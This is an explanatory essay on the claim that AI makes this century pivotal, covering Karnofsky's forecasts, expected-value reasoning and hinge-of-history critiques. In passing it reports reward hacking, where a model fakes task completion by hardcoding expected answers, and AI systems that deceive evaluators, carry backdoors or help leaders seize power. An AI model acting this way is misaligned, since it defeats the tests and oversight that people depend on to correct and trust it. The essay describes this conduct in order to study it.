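# What to do if AI makes this century pivotal: the practical advice and its critics

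## What does the belief claim, and what does it leave open?

The pivotal century claim is that, because of artificial intelligence (AI), what people do in this century will shape the long-run future more than what people do in other centuries. The long run here means thousands of years, and in some versions billions. Many who hold the view belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. They disagree sharply about what to do about it. Some want to speed up the AI companies they trust, while others want the whole field to slow down. Some donors give as much as they can now, and others invest the money to give more later.

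The best-known statement of the view is Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, a set of essays that Holden Karnofsky published on his own blog in 2021. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with good evidence behind them, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that takes more risks and is now called Coefficient Giving. He was Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive when he wrote the essays. In 2025 he joined Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models). 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), an interview by a career-advice organisation, points out that he has a large financial stake in Anthropic because his wife is its president and a co-founder. He led the work on the third version of the company's policy for managing severe risks from its models, according to GovAI's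 *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026).

Karnofsky's argument starts from economic history. Until a couple of hundred years ago, more food and other resources led to more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. This feedback loop broke when population growth levelled off and extra wealth made people richer rather than more numerous. AI could restore the loop if AI systems can do the inventing, because more resources would then buy more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and so more resources. Karnofsky calls such AI PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). He writes that standard growth models imply that a technology able to automate innovation completely would send productivity to infinity this century. In practice, growth would reach physical limits first, but it could do so within decades.

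PASTA is one form of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Timelines are estimates of when such AI, or a named milestone towards it, will arrive. Misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, and alignment is the work of preventing this. Karnofsky most fears an outcome in which misaligned systems spread through space in pursuit of their own goals and push humanity aside or wipe it out. He also considers a world of "digital people", conscious beings made of software that could copy themselves and run at different speeds. Such a world could be far better or far worse than the present one. In either case, humans as they are today would stop being the main force in world events, and whatever replaced them might build a civilisation stable enough to last for billions of years. The stakes look so large to him because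 choices made near the beginning of such a civilisation might never be revised.

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky estimated the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. If it arrives this century, he saw at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them would soon afterwards stop being the main force in events. If that happens too, he saw at least a 50% chance that their successors could create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a one in three chance that humans lose their central role this way and a one in six chance of both outcomes. These results are close to his overall probability of 15 to 30% that this is the most important century "in one sense or another".

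Forecast dates have moved closer since then. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord reports that on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the average forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most mental work) went from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. His own median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects a demanding version of AGI later, in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

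### Large events and the power to steer them

The phrase "most important century" tends to cover two different claims. The first is a prediction that AI will bring about events of enormous consequence. The second is that people alive now can change how those events turn out, and can tell well enough which changes would be improvements. Karnofsky's roadmap to the series, *The Most Important Century* (2021), puts the two together in a single bullet point. He predicts that humans will lose their place as the main force in the world, then writes, "This is our last chance to shape how that transition happens."

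The second claim does not follow from the first. In Cold Takes' *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, Karnofsky remarks in passing that the most important century for chimpanzees may have been a past one, perhaps one in which humans began to emerge. Little since then has mattered more to chimpanzees, but they could do nothing about humans' emergence.

The chimpanzees lacked leverage, which is how much a given amount of effort or money can change the long-run future at a given time. A century can have very high stakes but very low leverage. The outcome might depend on technical facts that nobody can alter, or on a few decision-makers whom outsiders cannot reach. People's actions might also affect the outcome greatly, but in ways too complex for anyone to foresee, so they could not steer it.

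Karnofsky argues that leverage over the future is unusually high now. He concedes that actions in earlier centuries also affect the far future, but says those effects were highly chaotic and unpredictable compared with the effects of actions taken close to the transition. The first person to plant grain, for example, changed the future more than almost anyone since, but could not have chosen the direction. This reasoning is sensible, though philosophers dispute the comparison between centuries in the "hinge of history" debate. But it supports only a relative conclusion. Someone working on AI in the 2020s may foresee the effects of their work much better than a medieval inventor could, and still not well enough to know whether they are helping.

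In Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), Karnofsky uses "most important century" to mean both that significant events are coming and that people alive today could alter the lives of a vast number of their successors, but only "if we can make sense of the situation enough to find helpful actions". He calls this a big "if", because many of the available actions could make things better or worse. For example, starting a new AI lab or campaigning for more caution and safeguards in AI development might each look obviously good to somebody, but he finds it very hard to say whether such actions make a good long-run outcome more likely. He also thinks that sending a trillion dollars to the right place would not be enough to let everyone relax about alignment.

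The 2021 forecast gives a chain of estimates that runs from the arrival of transformative AI, through the displacement of humans, to a lasting civilisation. It doesn't estimate the chance that a given person's action will improve the result, so a reader could accept every number in it and still not know what to do.

Karnofsky's view of the condition has since shifted, and by 2025 he thought helpful work had become much easier to find. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he listed 39 projects he wanted to see happen and described a field that had moved from theorising and persuasion to well-defined tasks with clear goals. The state of AI and of research on making it safe had changed since 2021, while the size of the future at stake had not.

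The phrase "most important century" may itself encourage people to merge the two claims. Karnofsky says he chose it largely as a wake-up call about how high the stakes seem, and that he would still think the series importantly right if some far later century turned out to matter more. A wake-up call conveys urgency, which is easy to mistake for guidance on what to do. Karnofsky tried to prevent this in the last essay of the series, *Call to Vigilance* (2021). He writes that the natural response to news of a possible billion-dollar company is to go for it, but that the news that this could be the most important century makes him feel a need to sit down and think. He therefore asks for vigilance where such a series would normally end with a call to action.

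### Why high stakes do not settle what to do

A simple calculation illustrates the gap between importance and guidance. The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. If an action has a 60% chance of gaining 1,000 units of whatever makes the future good and a 40% chance of losing 1,000, its expected value is 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 1,000, or +200. If the chance of success is instead 45% and the chance of failure 55%, the expected value is 450 − 550, or −100. This shift of 15 percentage points reverses the action's sign, which is whether it makes things better (positive) or worse (negative) overall.

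Then let someone become convinced that the century is pivotal, so that everything at stake is ten times as large as they had thought.

| Chance that the action helps | Expected value if it gains or loses 1,000 | Expected value if it gains or loses 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +200 | +2,000 |
| 45% | −100 | −1,000 |

The good action is now ten times as good and the bad one ten times as bad, but neither has changed sign. In general, if an action either gains or loses the same amount *S*, and *p* is the probability of the gain, its expected value is *pS* − (1 − *p*)*S*, or (2*p* − 1)*S*. Since *S* is positive, the sign depends only on whether *p* is above or below one half.

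The possible gain and loss need not be equal. If the gain is *G*, the loss is *L* and the chance of success is *p*, the action has positive expected value when *p* is greater than *L* / (*G* + *L*). If failure would do three times as much harm as success would do good, the chance of success has to exceed 75%, so an action with a 60% chance of gaining 1,000 and a 40% chance of losing 3,000 has an expected value of −600. Multiplying both *G* and *L* by ten leaves the threshold at 75%. But if the belief increases the possible loss more than the possible gain, perhaps because a permanent mistake allows no second attempt, the threshold rises, and an action's expected value can change from positive to negative. To know whether that has happened, one has to know how much the belief adds to the possible gain and how much to the possible loss, not only that the stakes are large.

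Importance still matters to a decision in two ways that the table leaves out. First, the sacrifice an action requires may stay the same as the stakes rise. If the person taking the 60% action must give up 500 units of income or effort, it is not worth taking at the lower stakes, where it brings in 200, but is well worth taking at the higher stakes, where it brings in 2,000. A belief in a pivotal century can therefore justify a much larger sacrifice, provided it is already clear that the action can be expected to do more good than harm.

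High stakes also make it more valuable to find out whether a project can be expected to do more good than harm. Suppose a project gains 1,000 units if it helps and loses 1,000 if it harms, and a donor thinks its chance of helping is equally likely to be 60% or 45%. The project's expected value is +200 in the first case and −100 in the second, so funding it without knowing which is right is worth +50 on average. If the donor can find out first, and fund the project only in the better case, the expected value is +100. The inquiry is therefore worth 50 units at these stakes and 500 at stakes ten times higher. This may help explain why Karnofsky counts research into the open strategic questions among the things clearly worth doing already.

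In real decisions, people have to estimate *p*. One example is the proposal to help a comparatively careful company get ahead of its rivals in AI. Whether this does good depends on how hard it is to prevent misaligned AI, whether the company stays careful once it leads, and whether its rivals respond by speeding up. The answers don't follow from the pivotal century claim. Two people could accept Karnofsky's exact forecast and agree about the stakes, yet one could put the chance that the proposal helps at 60% and the other at 45%. The first should support it and the second should oppose it. If both came to believe that the stakes were ten times higher, each would have ten times as much reason to press their case.

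## How sure must one be before acting on the belief?

Someone who doubts that this century is pivotal may still have good reason to act on the possibility. Let *q* be the probability that the century is pivotal, and suppose that a unit of effort has an impact of 1 in an ordinary century and *L* in a pivotal one. The expected impact of a unit of effort is then *qL* + (1 − *q*). If *q* is 20% and *L* is 100, this is 20 + 0.8 = 20.8. About 96% of the total comes from the pivotal case, even though the century is four times as likely to be ordinary.

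People usually have to choose between kinds of work, and some work does good only if the century is pivotal. Suppose a project on AI does *L* units of good in that case and none otherwise, while a project on something else does 1 unit either way. If *q* is one's credence that the century is pivotal, the AI project has the higher expected value whenever *qL* is greater than 1. If *L* is 100, any credence above 1% is enough.

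Because *L* measures leverage, *q* has to be the probability both that enormous events are coming and that people can steer them. Karnofsky's overall figure of 15 to 30% covered looser senses of "most important", so it is probably too high to use as *q*. Someone who thinks the events have a 20% chance of happening, and a 25% chance of being steerable if they do, gets a *q* of 5%. Lowering *q* from 20% to 5% reduces the expected impact from 20.8 to 5.95.

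### MacAskill's case against the hinge of history

Some philosophers think *q* should be far lower than 5%. Their debate concerns the hinge of history hypothesis, named after Derek Parfit's 2011 remark that "We live during the hinge of history". Parfit was thinking of the next few centuries. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) makes the idea relevant to decisions today by defining how influential a time is as the expected good that someone can do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. This depends partly on what people can know, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed all of history but had no way of knowing it was not influential. The hypothesis is that people alive now are among the most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live.

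MacAskill's first argument is about base rates. Before looking at any evidence, a random resident of Scotland should put their chance of being among its 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million. He thinks we should reason about our place in history the same way. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, our chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, which is about the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion are to come, our chance is one in a hundred million.

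Evidence can justify believing something that was very unlikely beforehand. Any particular order of a shuffled pack is extremely unlikely, yet people rightly believe what they see when someone deals the cards. But if the cards come out in perfect order, the more likely explanation is that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill finds the hinge hypothesis "fishy" in this way, because faulty reasoning could easily lead people to think their own time is special. Current events are vivid, and people who want more action on extinction risk have a motive to overstate it. Raising the hypothesis's probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten would require evidence about ten million times more likely if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a factor of about 3, and the arguments about AI that MacAskill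 was assessing were informal ones about the future.

MacAskill also argues by induction that later people will probably be better placed to do good than we are. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, lived in a society that celebrated torture, and had no idea how long humanity might last. MacAskill thinks such a person would have done more good by passing money on to us than by spending it. Even in 1970, people could do little about risks from AI or engineered pathogens. He expects this pattern to continue because knowledge and moral understanding will probably keep growing.

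MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual. If the world economy grew by just 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth this fast must be a brief phase. He concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but sees no strong reason to think they are alive now. He therefore thinks impartial altruists should generally invest, which for him includes recruiting more altruists.

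MacAskill's practical advice was closer to Karnofsky's than this suggests. In an earlier version of the paper, the forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he put his credence in the hypothesis at between 0.1% and 1%, though he said the figures felt made up. He also thought it plausible that people should put significant resources into whatever would be best at the hinge of history, whether their credence was 30% or 0.1%. The open question was how much to save for later. By 2025, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he was urging effective altruists to take on the mission of making the transition to a world with AGI go well.

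### Mogensen's replies

Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's hypothesis is different from Parfit's. Parfit thought the present decisive because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's hypothesis includes the assumption that humanity will have a vast future. If we knew MacAskill's version to be true, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent.

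An obvious repair is to require only that the *expected* number of future people be astronomical, but this changes the odds. Let *N* be the number of people, in millions, among whom we are comparing ourselves. If *N* is known, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1/*N*. If *N* is uncertain, the chance is the average of 1/*N* over its possible values, E(1/*N*), rather than one divided by the average of *N*, 1/E(*N*). A modest chance of a short future hardly affects the average of *N*, but it dominates the average of 1/*N*. Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. The prior is then at least 0.1/7,700, or about one in 77,000, which is some thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

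The mathematics is right, but MacAskill had a partial answer in a note he added to his forum post in March 2020. He proposed discussing only the combined claim that this is the most influential century *and* that an enormous future lies ahead. Believers in a pivotal century think that wise action now would probably make both true, so they should give the combination a substantial probability, but its prior is still tiny. Mogensen's figure is higher because of cases in which nobody comes after us. Effort in those cases is worth a great deal if it could have prevented the extinction and otherwise nothing, and we can't tell which by counting people.

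Mogensen's main objection to the inductive argument is that the line between spending and investing is unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment, yet he suggests that people in 1600 may have had direct influence by shaping lasting values, for instance through religious institutions. If investing means using resources now for the sake of the distant future, then everything done for that future is investment, and there is no choice to make between spending and investing. The classification matters because earlier people shaped the opportunities, abilities and goals of everyone after them. If that counts as influence, they may have had more of it than we do.

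The trend may not support investing in any case. Suppose spending and investing have both become more effective over the centuries, but have always been equally good. We would then see the trend MacAskill describes, but nobody would have a reason to prefer investing.

Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, examined six existing definitions of the hinge and one of their own. They looked for a definition that centred on human agency, was relevant to decisions and had implications for how to use resources, and found none that did all three. They conclude that the case for strong action on current risks does not depend on this being the most critical moment in history. The formula supports this conclusion, since *L* can be 100 in this century even if it is higher in another. MacAskill would answer that if a later time is more influential, people should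 send resources to it. That objection is stronger for money, which people can save for later, than for their working lives.

### Acting as if the century is pivotal

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement, has argued that people should act as if they live at the hinge of history even if they think they probably don't. The argument compares two mistakes:

1. If this is the hinge and people wait, they miss the best opportunity there will ever be. Humanity may even die out before they spend what they saved.
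2. If this is not the hinge and people act urgently, they waste some effort, but they or their successors may have centuries in which to notice and to save for the real one.
3. The first mistake is far worse than the second, so people should lean towards acting now even at a credence below 50%, much as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire.

The second step is the weakest, as its author partly concedes. If the decisive period begins in forty years, money and political goodwill spent today will be unavailable when they matter most. Suppose, in the formula, that savings are useless if the century is pivotal, because they come too late, and do *g* times as much good as spending now if it is not. With *q* at 20% and *L* at 100, acting now is worth 20.8 and waiting is worth 0.8*g*, so waiting is better only if *g* exceeds 26. With *q* at 1%, waiting is better once *g* exceeds about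 2. At low credences, it therefore matters how fast a donor's savings can grow in usefulness.

In *Rule high stakes in, not out*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2025) defends the general principle behind the argument. He writes that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, so even someone 99% sure of a model that implies low stakes should take little reassurance from it. In a comment below the post, he agrees that waiting at a pivotal time would be the worse mistake. But he would not act as if the hypothesis were true in every respect, because uncertainty may also justify some saving.

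The argument gives people a reason to act urgently but doesn't tell them what to do. An action could have a 60% chance of helping in an ordinary century but only a 45% chance in a pivotal one, and do as much harm when it fails as good when it succeeds. With the same *q* and *L*, its expected value is 20 × (0.45 − 0.55) + 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.4), or −1.84. A good record on ordinary problems hardly helps, because the pivotal case dominates the calculation and nobody has a record there. Chappell's principle does not apply when high stakes on one side cancel those on the other. He believes that many actions could do vast good without a comparable risk of harm, and he expects good-government norms to help the long-run future and nuclear war to damage it. Those cases are easier to judge than Karnofsky's example of a new AI lab.

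### Would it have convinced people in every century?

In the third century BC, Li Si, a statesman of the Chinese state of Qin, urged his king to conquer the rival lords at once, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages." MacAskill lists other times when people could have thought the same, including the birth of Christianity, the Reformation, the start of the Industrial Revolution and the two world wars.

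He uses such cases to estimate how strong the apparent evidence is. If people in even one of the past hundred centuries had strong-seeming but misleading evidence that they lived at the hinge, the false alarm rate is about 1%. The evidence can then multiply the odds by at most about 100, which raises a prior of one in 100,000 to one in 1,000.

Defenders of the argument can accept this record, because most people who buy insurance never need it. But each generation that reasons this way uses up resources, and if every generation does, none will save anything for the period that really is pivotal. Defenders can also say that the evidence is better now. Li Si could not point to economic growth that must soon end, or to forecasts of AGI within years or decades. This sets the present apart, though the forecasts are better evidence that the stakes are high than that people today have unusual leverage.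 MacAskill also allows that some people in the past, such as some of the founders of the United States, may have understood how influential they were.

### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God the best bet. The formula *qL* + (1 − *q*) leads to the same kind of reasoning because it sets no lower limit on *q*. If *q* is one in a trillion and *L* is 10<sup>15</sup>, the expected impact is about 1,001, nearly fifty times the figure when *q* is 20% and *L* is 100.

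In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) quotes a blogger who gives a 0.01% chance to a future with 10<sup>52</sup> happy people. On that basis, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10<sup>20</sup> would add 10<sup>28</sup> lives in expectation. Thorstad replies that anyone can invent a rival story with equally large stakes. He imagines a future dictator named Carol who tortures every living being for a very long time, much as critics of Pascal imagined gods who punish believers. The only way to choose between such stories is to argue about how likely each one is.

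Thorstad also points out how much has to be true for the stakes to be astronomical. The risk of extinction must be high now, perhaps 10 to 20% this century, then fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries and stay low for a million years or more. He doubts that this combination deserves a probability near 1%. People using the formula often treat *q* and *L* as independent, which is a mistake. An *L* of 100 requires only that effort now be unusually effective, while an *L* of 10<sup>15</sup> requires all of Thorstad's conditions and probably more. Combining the *q* for the first claim with the *L* for the second will greatly inflate the answer.

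Chappell replied in the comments that he had been explaining how expected value works, and that his 1% was an illustration for readers who find it reasonable. He finds a dangerous period followed by a safe one far more credible than the scenarios Thorstad invented, and he gives vanishingly low credence to Pascalian threats. They agree that a real 1% chance would matter a great deal, but disagree about whether the evidence justifies assigning one.

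Some thinkers would ignore probabilities below a cut-off. Thorstad cites the Marquis de Condorcet, who put it around one in 100,000, Émile Borel, who put it at one in a million, and Bradley Monton, who puts it at 5 in 10<sup>16</sup>. He also quotes Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, who answer that people sensibly wear seat belts against the one in a million risk of dying on a 500-mile drive. They suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. A $1,000 donation's proportional share of that chance would be one in 100 billion, which is below Condorcet's and Borel's cut-offs. But it makes more sense to judge the $1 billion project as a whole, since almost any large project looks pointless when divided into small enough parts.

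### Where ordinary prudence ends

A 1% risk can be enough to justify acting. In Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), a taxi driver offers to save five minutes by jumping a lifting bridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. A 1% risk can also justify a much larger commitment. *On expected utility, part 2* defends spending a career on preventing a 1% existential risk, even though the catastrophe would probably never have happened anyway.

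How far this applies to the pivotal century depends on *L* as well as *q*. The table gives the expected impact of a unit of effort, where 1 is its impact in an ordinary century.

| Credence that the century is pivotal | *L* = 10 | *L* = 100 | *L* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 | 20.8 | 2,000.8 |
| 1% | 1.09 | 1.99 | 101 |
| 0.1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 11 |
| One in a million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

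At a credence of 10% or more, acting on the belief is ordinary prudence, because it is justified even if *L* is modest. At around 1%, it is still prudent for someone with specific reasons to think that effort now counts at least a hundred times as much as usual. At 0.1%, work that pays off only in a pivotal century needs an *L* above 1,000, so the decision depends on a number that nobody knows how to estimate. Somewhere below that, the reasoning becomes Pascalian, though there is no exact boundary.

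Wearing a seat belt makes sense at much smaller probabilities because drivers have accident statistics to rely on and buckling up takes almost no effort. Nobody has statistics on pivotal centuries, and a person who puts the chance at one in a million could not easily say why it isn't one in a billion. How much a precaution demands also matters at 1%. The taxi passengers can avoid the risk by waiting five minutes, but a response to AI that demanded far more of people would need a stronger case.

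## Which actions are said to help in most scenarios?

In 2021 Karnofsky did not know whether alignment would be hard or easy, or whether transformative AI was ten years away or fifty, so he looked for robustly helpful actions, meaning actions likely to do good in most of the plausible scenarios. His list on Cold Takes has four, plus a fifth, donating, which he listed with a question mark.

### Karnofsky's list and his reasons

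The list begins with technical research on alignment. In 2021 this included using human feedback to train AI systems to summarise text well, working out how AI systems reason, and stopping image classifiers from badly misreading pictures designed to fool them. Some researchers also worked on the theory of how an AI could be very advanced without being dangerously unpredictable. Karnofsky thought such work might make misaligned AI less likely, and might also show how big the threat is. That would be useful even if alignment turned out to be easy, because people could then turn to other problems.

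He also wanted research into the strategic questions that made other actions hard to judge, such as whether AI systems will go from very limited to very capable quickly or gradually, whether it is better for governments or private companies to develop transformative AI, and what specifically a government should do if it gains the ability to speed up science dramatically. Such research doesn't commit anyone to a policy, so it seems unlikely to do much damage unless people come to trust a wrong answer more than they would have trusted their own guesses.

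Karnofsky's next item is helping governments and societies become "nicer". Helping a particular country get ahead in AI could make things better or worse, but giving it more inclusive values and more thoughtful decision-makers seemed good to him either way. This is the vaguest item on the list. He named no project that would achieve it, and people with opposite politics can all endorse it because they disagree about which values are better.

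Spreading ideas and building communities came fourth. Karnofsky thought the world was very short of people who expect AI to bring radical change, take the alignment problem seriously, and want the best outcome for the whole world rather than for their own country or finances. He particularly wanted such people inside AI companies and governments. He could not yet tell them what to do there, but he expected them to be well placed to help once somebody had worked it out. How much this helps therefore depends partly on whether the strategic research succeeds.

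Karnofsky had doubts about donating because he saw no easy way to turn money into better odds for the century. He thought the world lacked people paying attention to the problem and a good understanding of which concrete steps would help. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that the case for donating was getting stronger, since there was more useful work to fund. It had also become awkward for one or a few large funders to pay for everything. For instance, Open Philanthropy was still connected to Karnofsky, who was connected to Anthropic, so some organisations had reason to want money from elsewhere.

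He also changed his mind about alignment research. In the same interview he recalled that at Open Philanthropy he expected little from it, although he was willing to fund it. An action can be robustly helpful without helping much. He became far more positive once researchers had AI systems capable enough to experiment on. They can now train a model to misbehave and test ways of correcting it. One common fault is reward hacking, in which a model makes it look as though it has done a task, for example by writing the expected answers into a program that does not work. It apparently helps somewhat to tell the model during training that such tricks are acceptable, so that training does not teach it to disobey, and to tell it the opposite when people use it for real work.

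He had become less enthusiastic about persuasion. He doubted that even more public discussion of AI risk would achieve much, and he suspected that some people in the field were pleased when others agreed with them even if the risk had not fallen. Looking back on community building, he said it had been hard to know who joined, why they joined, or whether their joining was good.

### What he asked of people with an audience

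In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Karnofsky (2023) called his earlier suggestions "pretty lame" and tried to be more specific. Almost anyone can talk to friends about AI, but the essay is mainly for people an audience already trusts, such as journalists, novelists and bloggers. He asked them to prepare their audience to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument, which takes much more than agreeing that AI safety is important.

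He set this standard because convincing a friend that careless AI development is dangerous first requires convincing them that AI could be extremely powerful. The claim about power is easier to grasp, so the friend may accept it, miss the rest, and try to help their own country build AI first. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this happen in several significant cases, though he did not describe them. He was therefore wary of sharing either of two messages on its own, that powerful AI is important and may come soon, or that it is dangerous in some unspecified way.

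He preferred messages that make haste look less attractive. One is that misaligned AI could harm the people who build it. Another is that AI systems might behave deceptively, so reassuring test results might be misleading. He wanted people to hear that developers should have to show a system is safe before deploying it, that alignment research is good for society, and that companies may need to do things that make no commercial sense. He also wanted people to feel that the world is not ready. To spread these messages, he recommended repeated conversations with people one knows rather than viral posts.

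Some readers thought Karnofsky was asking for too much detail. One suggested a shorter message: AI could be very powerful, building it too quickly could be dangerous, and society should therefore fund much more safety research. This reader expected any further nuance to slow the message down. Another agreed that people should explain how AI might come to have dangerous goals, but warned that listeners could mistake one example for the whole problem and relax once somebody had fixed it. The short message mentions the danger of speed, which guards against the reaction Karnofsky feared. Neither he nor his readers offered more than personal experience as evidence of which version works better with audiences.

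### Robustness and expected value

Decision theorists have tried to define robust actions precisely. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty, when people can list several possible futures but cannot say how likely each one is. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed these methods at RAND, an American research organisation. They call a strategy robust if it does fairly well, compared with the alternatives, in a wide range of plausible futures.

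Regret is a common measure of how well an option does across scenarios. An option's regret in a scenario is the gap between its result and that of the best available option in that scenario. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Unlike maximising expected value, this doesn't require a probability for every scenario.

The payoffs in this table are invented, but they show how the two approaches can disagree.

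| Action | Hard alignment, soon | Easy alignment, soon | No transformative AI for decades | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a trusted developer | −10 | +8 | 0 | 14 |
| Build independent testing | +4 | +3 | +1 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

If alignment is hard, the best option is testing, at +4, so speeding up the developer, at −10, has a regret of 14. If alignment is easy, the best option is speeding up, at +8, so the regret is 5 for testing and 8 for doing nothing. Testing is chosen because its maximum regret is the smallest, although it is not the best option if alignment is easy. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky gave a similar reason for his interest in AI safety standards, saying that they matter almost regardless of which risk one is worried about.

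Suppose the first scenario, hard alignment soon, has probability *p*, the third has probability 0.2, and the second has the remaining 0.8 − *p*. Speeding up then has an expected value of −10*p* + 8(0.8 − *p*), or 6.4 − 18*p*, and testing has one of 4*p* + 3(0.8 − *p*) + 0.2, or 2.6 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.2, so speeding up has the higher expected value only when *p* is below 0.2.

People who know *p* well should use it, and Lempert and his colleagues agree that expected value is the right guide when the risks are well defined. But in an informal survey that Karnofsky cited in 2021, people working on long-term AI risk put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future at between below 5% and above 95%. That chance is not quite the same as *p*, but the estimates range from well below 0.2 to well above it.

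The philosopher John Broome, writing about climate change, recommends making a best guess at the probabilities and maximising expected value anyway. Mogensen and Thorstad describe the usual worry that an action that looks best on one guess may be catastrophic on others that the evidence does not rule out. In the example, as *p* goes from 0 to 0.8, the expected value of speeding up falls from 6.4 to −8, while that of testing stays between 2.6 and 3.4. *How to think about an uncertain future*, a post from within effective altruism, argues that expected value calculations suit charities with good evidence behind them but are often the wrong tool for long-term planning.

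Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities, but it does require payoffs, and people disagree about those too. Someone who trusts the developer enough could score speeding up at 0 instead of −10 when alignment is hard. The largest regret for speeding up would then be 4, and it would beat testing.

Strangely, the rule's choice can also change when the list gains an option that nobody following the rule would choose. One example is a crash government programme to build AI as fast as possible, scoring −30, +20 and 0. Its largest regret is 34, so it is not chosen. But its +20 raises the largest regret of testing to 17, while that of speeding up stays at 14, so speeding up becomes the choice. For this reason, Mogensen and Thorstad would judge options against a fixed standard instead of against each other. They add that this fits catastrophes better, since a catastrophe is still a catastrophe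 even if no available action could have prevented it.

*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes robust satisficing as an alternative to maximising expected value. People using this method set a fixed standard for a good enough outcome, then choose the option that meets it under the widest set of circumstances. If any score above −5 is good enough, testing passes in all three scenarios and speeding up passes in two, whether or not the crash programme is available. Doing nothing also passes in all three, but it scores below testing each time, which is a reason to reject it. If only +5 or better is good enough, speeding up passes in one scenario and testing passes in none. So the rule favours caution only for people who mainly want to avoid disaster.

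Another difficulty is that counting scenarios gives each one the same weight. Saying that testing helps in three scenarios and speeding up helps in two treats them much as if each had a probability of one third. Mogensen and Thorstad think it is hard to deny that this implicitly reintroduces probabilities.

### From general aims to particular projects

By 2024, researchers were writing more specific lists. *Non-alignment project ideas for making transformative AI go well* (Finnveden, 2024) collects projects that are not mainly about alignment. Most would be valuable even if AI were guaranteed to be aligned, and some would be especially valuable if misaligned AI were inevitable. The collection is therefore useful whether alignment is easy or hard, but it is not robust to different timelines, because the projects were chiefly meant for a world in which transformative AI arrives within about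 ten years.

In March 2026, Forethought, a research group that MacAskill co-founded in 2024, published a list of eight projects called *Concrete Projects in AGI Preparedness*. Forethought credits the list to MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. The newsletter edition is titled *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*. The table sets the eight projects beside the 2021 items they most resemble.

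| Karnofsky's 2021 list | Closest projects in the 2026 list |
|---|---|
| Technical research on alignment | Testing the character of AI systems; checking them for sabotage and backdoors; making deals with misaligned AI |
| Research into strategic questions | Getting AI to do this research |
| Better values and decisions in governments | AI tools for better public reasoning; AI tools for coordination |
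| Spreading ideas and building communities | A coalition of AI researchers |
| Donating | None |
| None | An institute for the governance of space |

The advice on strategic research has changed most. Karnofsky wanted people to study the open questions. Forethought wants AI systems that can study them, and thinks that getting these systems even three to six months sooner could matter a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to lag at this kind of reasoning, because correct answers are hard to establish and few people can grade the attempts well. They suggest collecting examples and ratings from people such as graduate students in philosophy. They also want someone to be ready to spend well over $100 million on running the systems once the systems are good enough.

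The advice to build a community has become a proposal for something close to a trade union. Technical staff at AI companies have power over their employers because they are hard to replace, but they will lose most of it when AI can do their work. The coalition would ask its members to refuse jobs at companies that cross certain red lines. It would also set conditions for joining a government project, such as requiring that the project's AI refuse to help with a blatant seizure of power.

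Other proposals call for tools rather than "nicer" governments. One tool would record what public figures claim and predict, then score them for accuracy. Another would let an AI inspect secret information and report only whether a country is keeping to an arms control agreement. These tools avoid some of the vagueness of the 2021 item, because rivals can want a treaty verified even if they don't share the same values.

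The 2026 list has no general entry for technical alignment research or for donating. Forethought deliberately chose projects that readers might not have thought much about, so this is weak evidence that it thinks less of either. A more informative change is the addition of checking AI systems for backdoors, which is partly a response to the fear of a coup. Forethought's *Our research* summarises a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson and two colleagues, who argue that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and so seize power without human supporters. Karnofsky had warned in 2021 that one person might gain permanent control of much of the galaxy, but nothing on his list was aimed directly at preventing it.

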